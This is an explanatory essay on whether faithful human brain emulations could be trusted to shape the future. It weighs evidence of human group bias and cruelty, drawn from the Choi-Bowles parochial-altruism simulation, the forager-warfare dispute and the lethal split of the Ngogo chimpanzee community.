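# Group bias and cruelty in uploaded human minds

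## The question: should uploaded humans be trusted with the future?

A brain emulation, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in very fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on a computer. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum writes in *Everything and More* that the hope is for the model to replicate all the psychological features of the original person. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it may not be feasible for decades, if ever.

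The argument about trusting uploads concerns faithful emulation, in which nobody deliberately changes anything. The program starts with the dispositions, memories and habits that the original person had at the moment of the scan. Many imagined emulations are different. Bradley and Saad, for example, describe Emma, an emulation whose makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then, whenever Emma makes a choice they dislike, erase her memory and adjust her settings. Emma's final character owes at least as much to her engineers as to any volunteer. A faithful copy keeps whatever traits the person had, including grudges. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible later revival, quotes one respondent's remark that a faithful copy of somebody keen on uploading would go on expressing that enthusiasm "by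 definition of faithful emulation".

Designed AI is an artificial mind that people build or train without copying any one brain. It includes the systems behind today's chatbots. These systems pick up some human traits because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing. But unlike an upload, which takes its whole starting character from one person, they learn from millions of writers, and the companies that train them then shape their conduct further.

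### Two possible heirs

People compare uploads with designed AI because either could end up making the decisions that shape the coming centuries. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons why uploads might become very powerful: they could think much faster than biological humans by running on faster hardware, and they could be copied as easily as any other computer file. A single upload might become a vast population of very fast thinkers. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy dominated by such copies. Designed AI has the same advantages. Whichever arrives first, biological humans might soon no longer run the world, and some people have started to ask which successor they would prefer.

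Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked about both designing humanity's successors and uploading human brains. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* cites a 2017 blog post in which he predicted that humans would design their own successors, something no other species has done. It also quotes a 2016 interview in which he said of uploading brains to the cloud, "I'd love that." Others have skipped uploading and focused on designed AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, where former member of Congress Brad Carson objected that he wanted AI to be a tool.

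The subject is touchy enough that people dispute who holds which view. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (November 2026) reported on a quarrel among AI companies over whether humans should willingly step aside. Rival leaders objected to a view, supposedly common inside the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to attribute such a view to him. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he added that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". It would presumably apply to government by a few uploads as well. But this argument is about who has the right to rule, and it doesn't settle whether AIs or uploads would have better values if they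 did come to rule.

### The case for uploads

The best-known reasons for preferring uploads come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2014. Humans have a lifetime's practice at predicting other humans, so they should be able to reason about uploads. Uploads would have motivations and values like those of the people they came from. And because emulation needs huge investment in scanning hardware, the rest of the world should see it coming. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, summarizes these reasons and responds to each. People may not be able to follow a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Inherited motivations are a "double-edged sword", since they may include aggression and power-seeking. And crude emulations might speed up work on the next generation, so the change could still come quickly.

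Of these reasons, the inheritance of values has to carry most of the weight when the question is the long-run future. Predictability and fair warning help during the handover, but they do little to make the following thousand years go well. As an argument, the case runs like this:

1. A copy of a human has human values.
2. Human values are good enough.
3. So a future run by copies of humans would be good enough.

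If we assume, for argument's sake, that emulation works and that the copy is the person, it follows almost immediately that the copy has human values. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) likewise says that an emulation begins as an exact replica of the original personality, with that person's memories, traits and internal value system.

It comes automatically on only one reading of "human values", however. The phrase can mean the ideals that people endorse when they think carefully, such as fairness, mercy and an end to war. It can also mean the motives that people act on, which include those ideals along with spite, loyalty, boredom and the wish to win. A faithful copy certainly has the motives, but it has the ideals only as far as the original did, and lives up to them about as often. So anyone who accepts the first premise because copying preserves everything has to judge the second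 premise by all the motives. Switching to the ideals at that point would make the argument invalid.

"Good enough" also needs defining, because the standard could be comparative or absolute. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulations need only be safer than the other routes to powerful AI to count as an improvement. By that comparative standard, a fairly nasty upload could still be the right choice if the designed alternative were worse. The absolute standard is whether a future in the hands of copied humans would be worth having at all. Evidence about human cruelty bears directly on the absolute standard. It also bears on the comparative one, but that comparison requires evidence about designed minds too, which some writers expect to turn out better than human ones.

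Human values work tolerably well among humans partly because neighbours object, courts step in, rivals are about equally strong, and even tyrants die. Those checks would constrain a fast, copyable mind much less. *3. Uploading*, an essay on ethics for a society that contains AIs and uploads, warns that uploads would not be aligned with humans or with one another, meaning that their goals would not fit together, because humans are not aligned with other humans. The case for trusting uploads with the future therefore needs a stronger premise than it seems to, which is that human values are good enough for someone whom nobody can easily stop.

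Evidence about group bias and cruelty bears on the premise that human values are good enough. Studies of chimpanzees that kill their neighbours, or of volunteers who divide money between strangers in a laboratory, can help show what a perfect copy of a human mind would contain, though not whether a program matches a brain. If ordinary people favour their own side, and some will also pay to hurt outsiders or enjoy doing so, then more accurate copies of people will reproduce those traits more accurately too, so better scanning does not support the premise.

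Defenders of uploads can narrow their claim from humans in general to well-chosen humans. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a 2017 proposal by Eth that emulation is probably the best path to safe artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities), especially if the brains belong to particularly moral people. *Uploading Brain into Computer* likewise treats the choice of the first person as critical. How much this helps depends on how many people lack the worrying traits and whether anyone can identify them beforehand, which would be difficult because candidates for that much power would have strong reasons to appear moral.

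However, a list of human cruelties can easily, and unintentionally, make the end of human control seem less tragic or even good. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why some people come to welcome replacement by AI, names this emphasis on the worst of the human condition as one of the causes. Evidence of human cruelty counts against uploads only to the extent that they would have the same traits, and it shows nothing about designed AI.

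### Where a trait lies

Whether an uploaded copy would share a person's trait depends on whether the trait comes from the person's disposition, what they have learned, the state of their body or their situation. For example, a Tottenham Hotspur supporter's strong dislike of Arsenal, a neighbouring football club in north London, could come from one or more of these.

Part of her dislike of Arsenal is disposition, a lasting tendency of her brain. She takes sides readily, cares a lot about belonging, and angers quickly. These traits aren't specific to Arsenal, so if she had grown up in Glasgow or Buenos Aires, she would have disliked another club.

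She learned to dislike Arsenal in particular from other people. They taught her the songs and the grievances, including one from 1919, when the clubs of the Football League voted Arsenal into the top division in Tottenham's place. Her father told her about the vote, and it bothers her even though it happened long before she was born.

Bodily state is the body's chemistry at the time. On the afternoon of the match she has had two pints and little sleep, and her heart is pounding. On Tuesday morning she has the same temperament and grievances, but she makes a joke at most.

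Situation means the circumstances that trigger the behaviour. At the match, she stands among thousands of Tottenham supporters while Arsenal supporters sing insults at them from behind a row of stewards. At work, she sits next to an Arsenal supporter whom she likes and has lent money.

Suppose engineers make a faithful emulation of her. The copy is as quick to take sides as she is and as annoyed about 1919, because the disposition and the learned content are both lasting features of the brain.

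An upload's bodily state depends on what the engineers simulate. Many people picture emulation as copying the brain's wiring diagram, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that the diagram omits neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond) and signals that travel outside the ordinary connections between neurons. Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, doubts that wiring alone would be enough if neurochemistry matters to the mind. He also finds the claim that a mental state is nothing more than its role in the system much less obvious for motivational states than for beliefs. Hostility is at least partly a motivational state, so this doubt applies to it.

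If emulation works, the program includes whatever brain chemistry keeps a person recognisably herself. Somebody still has to decide how much of the rest of the body to simulate, including whether the copy has adrenal glands, gets hungry or can get drunk. An upload without adrenaline might be calmer and kinder. But a racing heart and a knotted stomach accompany fear and remorse as well as rage, so a copy that never felt them might also find it easier to hurt someone and carry on. Without an emulation to test, we can only guess which way the change would go.

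The copy's situation depends on the world she lives in. In a world without football, her dislike of Arsenal might never surface. Other triggers could replace it, most obviously the division between uploads and biological humans, which offers a new "us" and "them" to a woman who takes sides readily. *AGI Safety Literature Review* raises the more general worry that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its environment and abilities will be so different.

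An uploaded mind would keep traits that appear only in certain situations. Someone who turns vicious only in a mob has a brain with that susceptibility even on quiet days, and the copy keeps it even if no mob ever forms. The situation determines whether the susceptibility does any harm. Anyone who defends uploads by saying that people are only cruel under bad conditions therefore needs to explain who will keep the conditions good, for how long, and what happens if the uploads are in charge of them.

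### Evolved, common, unchangeable

People arguing about human nature tend to conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that a trait evolved, that it is common today, and that nobody can change it.

A trait counts as evolved here if natural selection favoured it among our ancestors. People can still learn to act differently. A liking for sugar is plausibly an evolved trait, and most people have it, but many learn to drink their tea without sugar. Evolved traits also need not be common. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread through natural selection in some populations, but most adults in the world do not have it.

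A trait can be common without having evolved itself. Most adults alive today can read, but writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time hardly anyone used it. People learn to read in school, using abilities that did evolve, such as sharp vision and speech. Group hostility could be similar. People may have evolved a readiness to form groups, which particular societies train into hatred.

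A trait can also be very hard to change even if it came entirely from upbringing. Adults who grew up speaking only Japanese have trouble hearing the difference between the English sounds *r* and *l*, and practice helps only so far, although young babies in Japan hear the difference well. Similarly, the Tottenham supporter did not evolve to dislike Arsenal, and most people have no opinion about the club, but she may well dislike it for the rest of her life.

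The three claims affect the case for uploads in different ways. How common a trait is determines whether choosing the right person to copy would avoid it. How changeable it is determines whether a copy that has the trait could lose it through ordinary experience, as the original might have done, without engineers rewriting the copy's mind and so giving up on faithful emulation. Evolutionary origin determines neither by itself. It gives some reason to expect a trait to be widespread and to be part of people's disposition, but that expectation has to be checked against evidence from people alive now.

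## A simulation of how war could favour hostile altruists

Natural selection may have favoured hostility to outsiders among our ancestors, but it is hard to see how. Suppose one member of a band of hunter-gatherers joins a raid on the neighbours while another stays in camp. If the raid succeeds, both can use the new hunting ground, but only the raider risked his life for it. The one who stayed behind should leave more children on average, and after enough generations there should be no raiders left. Generosity is hard to explain for the same reason. Someone who shares meat with the whole band bears the whole loss but gets only a small part of the benefit, so people who eat and never share should do better.

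Parochial altruism is self-sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Choi and Bowles (2007) argue that each trait could have helped the other evolve. Hostile people get their groups into wars, and people who will risk death for the group win them. Groups with many parochial altruists could then have replaced other groups, even though parochial altruists did worse than everyone else within each group. Biologists call this group selection. Choi and Bowles built a computer simulation to test whether it could work under conditions like those of about 10,000 years ago and earlier.

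### Two genes and four types

Each simulated person has two genes. One makes the person an altruist or a nonaltruist, and the other makes them parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. Arrow (2007) gives the four resulting types more memorable nicknames in *The Sharp End of Altruism*, a commentary that MindBlog (2007) excerpts.

| Type | Pays to help the group | Gains from peaceful dealings with outsiders | Fights in wars | Arrow's nickname |
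|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes | Generous warrior |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No | Philanthropist |
| Parochial nonaltruist | No | No | No | Bully |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | No | Yes | No | Selfish trader |

The simulated population consists of 20 groups of 26 people. The 26 are a single generation, so with other generations included they stand for about 78 people, or roughly three foraging bands acting together. Everybody starts out as a tolerant nonaltruist, and the other three types appear only through mutation. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, list the steps that the program repeats 50,000 times, once for each generation:

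1. Each group meets another. The chance that the meeting is hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If it is peaceful, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person on the other side.
2. A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The group with more of them wins with a probability of one half plus half the gap. Otherwise the war is a draw.
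3. In any war, each parochial altruist on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If one side loses, each of its surviving members, fighter or not, then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap. Children of randomly paired members of the winning group take the empty places.
4. Within each group, every altruist pays a cost *c* of 0.01 to produce a benefit *b* of 0.02, which all *n* members of the group share equally.
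5. The group produces its next generation. People with higher payoffs are more likely to become parents, and a child gets each gene from one parent or the other at random. Mutation occasionally (at a rate of 0.005) replaces what the child inherited with a random draw.
6. A quarter of each group leaves for a common pool, and the program deals these migrants back out to the groups at random.

Economists call the fourth step a public-goods game, in which *b* > *c* > *b*/*n*. Because *b* is larger than *c*, each member of a group made up entirely of altruists contributes 0.01 and receives 0.02. But *c* is larger than *b*/*n*, so an altruist gets back less than 0.001 from her own contribution. Whatever the others do, she would be better off keeping her 0.01.

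Several of these choices make it harder for parochial altruism to spread. Altruists do not seek out other altruists as partners. A parochial altruist and a tolerant nonaltruist have children of all four types in equal proportions, so reproduction keeps breaking up the combination of parochialism and altruism. Choi and Bowles also checked whether fighters benefited overall from improving their own group's chances. They found that a parochial altruist in the simulation would expect to leave substantially more descendants by switching to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that the group would lose.

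### One meeting, worked through

Suppose that in group one 50% of members are parochial altruists and 40% are tolerant, and that in group two 30% are parochial altruists and 60% are tolerant. The other 10% of each group are parochial but won't fight. The chance of a peaceful meeting is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the chance of a hostile one is 0.76. The groups' shares of parochial altruists differ by 0.2, so a hostile meeting becomes a war one time in five. The chance of war is 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.152. The most likely outcome, at about 61%, is a standoff with no trade and no deaths.

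If there is a war, group one wins with a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The other 40% of wars are draws, and group two cannot win outright. Whether group one wins or draws, on average about two of its 13 fighters die, along with about one of group two's eight or so. If group one wins, half of group two's survivors also die, because 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This leaves group two with about 12 of its original 26 people, and children of group one's members take most of the vacant places.

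Even when group one wins, its fighters fall from 50% of the group to about 46%, because everyone who died on the winning side was a fighter. Taking over group two can make up for this loss, depending on how lopsided the war was. Suppose, for simplicity, that every altruist in both groups is also parochial, and that after a draw each group replaces its own dead. Altruists make up 40% of the 52 people before the war, about 42% after a victory for group one and about 37% after a draw. Averaged over the two outcomes, they end up slightly below 40%, so this war does not help them.

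If the gap is twice as large, say 60% parochial altruists in one group and 20% in the other, the defeated group dies out entirely, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. A victory then raises the altruists' share of the two groups from 40% to about 56%. Victory is also more likely, at 70%. Including draws, their average share after such a war is about half. Parochial altruism spreads in the model through massacres of groups with few fighters.

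### Peaceful traders and warlike altruists

Over a long run, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists and about 15% are parochial. Only 4% are both, and about a quarter of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people carry each gene, two-thirds are parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can stay in either state for a very long time, then switch to the other in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. A series of chance events in mutation, migration and the pairing of groups can trigger the change.

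The warlike state involves less killing than its name suggests. Wars are most frequent when between 40% and 70% of people are parochial altruists. Above that range, most groups are about equally strong, and strong groups mostly don't fight each other. Choi and Bowles report that 3.6% of the population dies in war in each generation. Arrow notes that war in only 10 to 20% of encounters can maintain high levels of parochial altruism.

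Larger groups and more migration both reduce the number of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths, because they make groups more alike in their share of altruists. Two groups of 26 people drawn at random from the same population will often differ in that share by 10 percentage points or more, whereas two groups of 260 rarely will. Migration also narrows these differences. When the differences are smaller, groups go to war less often and a defeat harms the losers less, so there is less selection between groups.

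The result also depends heavily on the killing of people who did not fight. Without it, war would kill only fighters and do almost nothing to spread their genes. The simulation produces more parochial altruists when the losing group loses more people. In a variant, the victors kill fewer of the losers, and the victors' surviving fighters have children with the remaining losers. This favours parochial altruism even more strongly. Plausible changes to how much altruism harms the altruist and benefits others make little difference.

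### How much war is enough?

Biologists had doubted that group selection could do this in humans. The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, traces the doubt mainly to the view that human groups differ too little genetically. To put a number on how much war would be needed, Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, derived a condition under which a gene for altruism spreads:

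F / (1 − F) > c / (2kλ) − 1/n

Here F is the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups, as opposed to within them. The cost c is now the altruist's loss in expected offspring, k is the chance per generation that a group fights a war in which the loser is eliminated, λ is how strongly extra altruists raise a group's chance of winning, and n is the group's size. The condition is easier to meet when groups differ more, fight more often or gain more from having altruists. Rearranged, it gives the largest cost that altruism could impose and still spread:

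c* = 2kλ × (F / (1 − F) + 1/n)

Bowles applied the model to Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land in northern Australia, using genetic data and records of war deaths. Among the Murngin, war caused about 21% of deaths. Since groups lose half of all wars on average, k is twice that, or 0.41. With F at 0.04, n at 26 and λ at 2, altruism could spread even if each altruist had up to 13% fewer surviving offspring. Among the more peaceful Anbara, with 4.5% of deaths in war, the limit is 2.9%. Even a 3% loss is large, since without conflict between groups it would cut altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations.

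Bowles acknowledges that nobody can measure λ for hunter-gatherers, so its value is a guess, and c* is proportional to it. Unlike the simulation, the formula includes a gene for serving one's group in war but none for hating outsiders, and it takes the frequency of war as an input. The case that hostility itself evolved therefore still rests on the 2007 model.

To estimate how common war was, Bowles collected 15 archaeological estimates and eight ethnographic ones, which came from anthropologists' and historians' accounts of living foragers. On average, war accounted for 14% of all deaths, about four times the rate in the simulation's warlike state. The estimates ranged from none at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia. Bowles lists errors that could make this average too high or too low. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish burials with signs of violence, which would raise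 it. But most fatal wounds leave no trace on a skeleton, which would lower it. When United States Army surgeons treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone. Skeletons also often can't show whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own.

### The dispute over forager war

Fry and Söderberg (2013) give a much more peaceful picture in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*. They took 21 mobile forager societies from a standard anthropological sample and collected every killing that the main early ethnographies describe, 148 in all. Where the record was clear, 55% of these events had one killer and one victim. Typical motives were jealousy, insults and revenge on a particular murderer. About a third of the events were disputes between groups, and three-quarters of those took place in one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.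 In the other 20 societies, 15% of the events were disputes between groups. Ten of the 21 societies had no recorded killing by more than one person. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were homicides and a minority were war. They also objected that Bowles's data included massacres of indigenous people by armed ranchers and settlers.

In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that his model depends on the share of all deaths that occur in fights between groups, whereas they had counted the share of killings. Suppose 100 people die in a generation, eight of them in quarrels at home and four in raids. Raids account for only a third of the killings, but 4% of all deaths, which is more than the simulation's 3.6%. The Tiwi are the outlier for violence in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but they are below average by Bowles's measure, at 10% of deaths. When he removed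 the two estimates that involved killings by people who were not hunter-gatherers, his average fell only from 14% to 13%.

Bowles also argued that the sample understates ancient war. It leaves out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal, and all 21 societies lived under states that tried to suppress raiding. He rejected sorting killings by motive, because if several members of one group cooperate to kill a member of another, the effect on the next generation is the same whether they did it for land or to avenge a brother.

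The anthropologist Glowacki (2024) later made a more damaging criticism in *The controversial origins of war and peace*. He went back to the ethnographies and found that Fry and Söderberg's method gives a society no war deaths whenever the author describes warfare but not a specific death. The Yukaghir of Siberia appear in their data with one lethal event, a case of cannibalism during a famine, but the same ethnography describes Yukaghir men who looked out for people of two neighbouring groups to kill, and villages that posted watchmen against raids. The book on the Kaska of north-western Canada describes scalping and the capture of women, and the one on the Andaman Islanders describes dawn attacks on sleeping camps. Glowacki adds that including 13 cases that Fry and Söderberg excluded raises the share of killings that were between groups from 34% to 43%, and that another researcher's recount,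 without the unclear cases, gives 50.8%.

Glowacki has a stake in the dispute, since he co-wrote the account of human raiding, modelled on chimpanzee raids, that Fry and Söderberg were attacking. But his examples are specific, and he also criticizes arguments that trace human war back to a chimpanzee-like ancestor, which he says often overlook how much chimpanzee populations differ in aggressiveness. He concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups both predate farming. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier surveys that war occurs among mobile foragers, though its scale, frequency and severity vary.

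Bowles, then, has the stronger argument on the narrow question that the model raises, but his 14% is much less certain than a single figure suggests. None of the dated sites on his list is older than about 16,000 years, and our species is roughly 300,000 years old. If war was rare for most of that time, the simulation describes conditions that few of our ancestors experienced.

Newer excavations and re-examinations have not closed that gap. Isabelle Crevecoeur and her colleagues re-examined Jebel Sahaba, the Nubian cemetery behind Bowles's 46%, and attribute the injuries to repeated skirmishes, raids or ambushes at least 13,400 years ago, according to Science News' *Hunter-gatherers first launched violent raids at least 13,400 years ago*. Repeated small fights resemble the simulation more than a single battle would. The evidence from Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, is weaker. *Bioarchaeology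 and evidence of violence*, a study of a burial in South Africa, reports that some researchers think a group of foragers was killed there about 10,000 years ago, while others think some of the damage to the bones happened after death.

Evidence of violence need not be evidence of war. People on the Atacama coast of northern Chile lived by fishing, hunting and gathering for 10,000 years and injured one another throughout that time. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* reports chemical traces in their remains which suggest that the fights took place within local groups. In the simulation, killings of that kind would give parochial altruists no advantage.

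Archaeologists disagree about how to interpret the lack of evidence of war before these sites. In *War Before History* (2008), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that war emerged from a warless background. He wrote that most archaeologists held a middle position, seeing no evidence of war among many early peoples but not claiming that there was a time before war. In *The Origins of War*, a review of archaeological evidence from around the world, Meijer (2024) finds that relations between groups varied considerably over time and between regions, and treats that variability as the real evolutionary puzzle.

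### What invented genes can show

If the death rates were about right, the simulation would answer the objection that parochial altruism could not have evolved because it is too harmful to the individual. It shows only that, under the model's assumptions, such altruism can evolve in groups of realistic size with a good deal of migration. Choi and Bowles made up the two genes, and they acknowledge that "we have not shown that a warlike genetic predisposition exists". They add that there is no evidence that the genes exist, or that such genes could produce behaviour as complicated as helping others and waging war.

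The model produces a peaceful state as well as a warlike one, and it doesn't establish which of them our ancestors lived in or whether they switched between the two. It also reduces people to two either-or traits. A simulated parochial is hostile to every outsider for life, whereas a real person may trade with one neighbouring band and raid another. Even aggression may not be a single trait. *Origins of violence*, a study of primates, argues that its mild and lethal forms evolved separately.

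The model could also work without genetic inheritance. Bowles notes that his 2009 formula applies even more strongly to behaviour that people pass on by teaching, partly because neighbouring groups differ more in culture than in genes. A history of war could therefore have left people with warlike customs but no warlike instincts. Choi and Bowles say that cultural learning must be added to the model before drawing conclusions about people today, because teaching and experience can readily redirect or even override human parochialism.

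The simulation bears on disposition, one of the four places where a trait can lie. It gives a reason to think that people could have an inborn readiness to help their own side and fight the other. A faithful emulation would keep that readiness if its original had it. A better person to copy might then be hard to find, because tolerant altruists, whom most of us would choose, are rare in both of the model's stable states. The record of killings bears more on learned content and situation, since foragers raided in some places and periods and lived peacefully in others. Neither kind of evidence concerns bodily state.

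## The Ngogo chimpanzees: killing between groups and within a divided one

The simulation assumes that a group can gain by killing its neighbours. Nobody can check this for the foragers of 10,000 years ago, but primatologists have checked a similar claim in wild chimpanzees. Since 1995 they have recorded births and deaths in a community at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park.

A chimpanzee community is a group of males, females and young that share a territory. Its members split into small parties and meet again. Males usually stay for life, but most females move to another community when they mature. Communities are mostly hostile to each other, and several males from one will sometimes gang up on a member of a neighbouring one and kill it.

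### More land and more young

Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring communities, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they took over land there, enlarging their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, asked whether the community then raised more young. They compared the three years before the expansion with the three years from February 2010, which was eight months after the chimpanzees began using the new land, because a chimpanzee pregnancy lasts that long.

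Females gave birth to 15 infants in the earlier period and 37 in the later one. After accounting for the females' ages, Wood and colleagues estimate that a female was 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year after the expansion (plausible range 1.3 to 4). An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. Chimpanzee mothers who lose an infant tend to conceive again sooner, so births can rise because more infants die. That does not explain the increase here, because infant deaths fell.

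The most likely explanation is that the females had more land to feed on and competed less with one another for food. Infants may also have been safer, because chimpanzees often kill the infants of other communities and Ngogo now had fewer neighbours to do so. Wood and colleagues also checked whether the baby boom could be due to a long-term increase in fruit at Ngogo instead of the killings. They found that the monthly share of trees in fruit was no higher in the three years after the expansion than in the three years before.

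Earlier studies found that females at Gombe in Tanzania had more young when their community's territory was larger, and that females at Taï in Ivory Coast had more young in groups with more males, but neither study traced the benefit to killing. At Ngogo, researchers recorded the killings, the new land and the births in one community, which makes this the first direct evidence that such killing can lead to more offspring. The Ngogo evidence also counts against the view that chimpanzees kill one another because humans have disturbed them, since the forest there is relatively undisturbed and nobody lives along the edge of the territory. Brian Ferguson, who argued that human war emerged from a warless past, is among those who hold that view.

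But this is one community that expanded once, with no similar community that stayed in its old territory for comparison. If the three years before 2009 happened to be bad, some of the improvement would have come without the expansion. The sample is also small, so while the best estimate is that infants faced 5.7 times the risk of death before the expansion, anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times would fit the data. Wood and colleagues calculate that a female who lived to 50 in the later conditions would have 7.4 offspring that reached the age of three, compared with 2.2 in the earlier conditions. That would require the good years to last for decades, but the researchers measured only three, and by 2015 the community was breaking apart.

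The gains also went to the community as a whole. Ngogo males fathered all the infants, so they benefited as a group, but Wood and colleagues did not compare males who joined the attacks with males who stayed behind. Their result supports the assumption that groups can gain from killing. It doesn't explain why any one male would take the risk, which is the problem the simulation was meant to solve.

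Ngogo is also an extreme case. Its chimpanzees killed 1.38 neighbours a year, the highest rate in any community under long-term study, according to *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, a study from Gabon. Across sites, communities with more males killed more, and Ngogo was exceptionally large.

### How the community divided

For two decades the Ngogo chimpanzees formed a single community, which grew to about 200 members, making it the largest known. Most belonged loosely to one of two clusters, the Western and the Central. Chimpanzees switched between clusters, mated across them and defended one territory together. A photograph from before the split shows Central chimpanzees embracing Western ones before they all faced a group of outsiders.

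On 24 June 2015 the primatologist Aaron Sandel saw a Western party approach a Central one. Normally they would have mingled and then separated. According to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*, the Western chimpanzees went quiet and then ran, and the Central ones chased them. The clusters avoided each other for the next six weeks, which nobody had seen them do before. Down To Earth's *When bonds break* adds that no infant conceived after March 2015 had parents from both clusters.

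By 2017 the clusters had separate territories and patrolled the borders. By 2018 the split was complete, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years the smaller Western group, whose members had run away in 2015, made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

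The true toll is probably higher. Another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness, and nobody found their bodies. The researchers have recorded at least two more attacks since their analysis ended in 2024. *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026), a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, gives 28 deaths since 2018.

To find out when the community split, the researchers used records that John Mitani, who has studied Ngogo since 1995, collected between 1998 and 2022. *Data from: Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026), the files that accompany the paper, describes how Mitani followed one adult male at a time for an hour and noted every ten minutes who was grooming whom and who was sitting close by. From these notes the researchers built a social network for each year, in effect a table of how strong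 the tie was between every pair of animals. One set of networks covers 77 males. Another covers 219 chimpanzees of both sexes and combines grooming, closeness and travelling together into a single measure.

They then applied change-point detection, a statistical method that searches a series for the moment when its pattern shifts. The method does not require a suspected date, so its result does not depend on Sandel's impression of one strange afternoon. It dated the change to 2015, when the males' single network began to fragment. By 2018 the network had settled into two.

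### Why it may have split

Sandel and colleagues suspect the split had several causes. The community was unusually large, and a chimpanzee can maintain only a limited number of relationships. Members of the community competed for food and mates. In 2014, several adult males died who may have linked the two clusters through companions in both. The ranking among the males changed the next year.

If size was a cause, the earlier killings may have helped bring on the split, because births surged after them. That is a guess, and the researchers' proposed causes are not much firmer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*, Miquel Llorente, a psychologist at the University of Girona who studies primates, says the researchers documented how and when the community broke up but inferred the reasons from correlations. He adds that the deaths and the change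 of leader could have been symptoms of an older instability, and thinks the community may simply have grown too large for the available food. Ana María Fidalgo, president of the Spanish Primatology Association, points out that the study concentrates on males and covers what the females did in much less detail.

The only similar case to compare is Gombe, where Jane Goodall saw her main study community split in two in the 1970s. Over the next four years, members of the larger group, Kasekela, killed the adult males and one female of the smaller one, Kahama. As at Ngogo, before the split the males had formed cliques, competition for mates had increased, new males had reached the top rank, and males who linked the two sides had died. Because so many suspected causes occurred together both times, comparing the two cases cannot show which causes mattered.

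Some primatologists had doubted whether the Gombe split was natural, because Goodall's team gave the chimpanzees bananas. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, so their split shows that a community can divide and turn to killing without being fed, though the bananas may still have made a difference at Gombe. Genetic evidence suggests that a chimpanzee community divides permanently only about once every 500 years.

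### Former companions as targets

Ngogo chimpanzees had killed neighbours before, but Sandel and colleagues report killings of animals that the killers had lived alongside for years. This applies mainly to the seven adult males. Most of the 17 infants were probably born after the clusters had stopped mixing, so the Western chimpanzees would never have known them as companions.

The Western males treated the Central males much as Ngogo males had always treated outsiders. The hostility seems to have been of the same kind, now directed at a new set of outsiders. In the University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), Sandel says the new group identities are overriding old cooperative relationships.

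Chimpanzees have no religion, ideology or language that could have marked the two sides. Sandel and colleagues therefore challenge the idea that cultural markers such as ethnicity and religion are the main drivers of human war. Sandel argues that if broken relationships are enough to cause killing among chimpanzees, cultural markers may be secondary in humans, and keeping up friendships across a divide may do more for peace than teaching people about each other's cultures.

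The first part of this argument is sound, because something that was absent cannot have been necessary. But the killings don't show that group membership alone was the cause, since the two groups also had a border to fight over, and food and mates to compete for. The step to humans is weaker still. Chimpanzees in a community know one another individually, whereas most people in a human nation will never meet and use flags, accents and creeds to recognise which strangers are on their side. Such markers may therefore be essential to war between nations, even though chimpanzees can fight without them.

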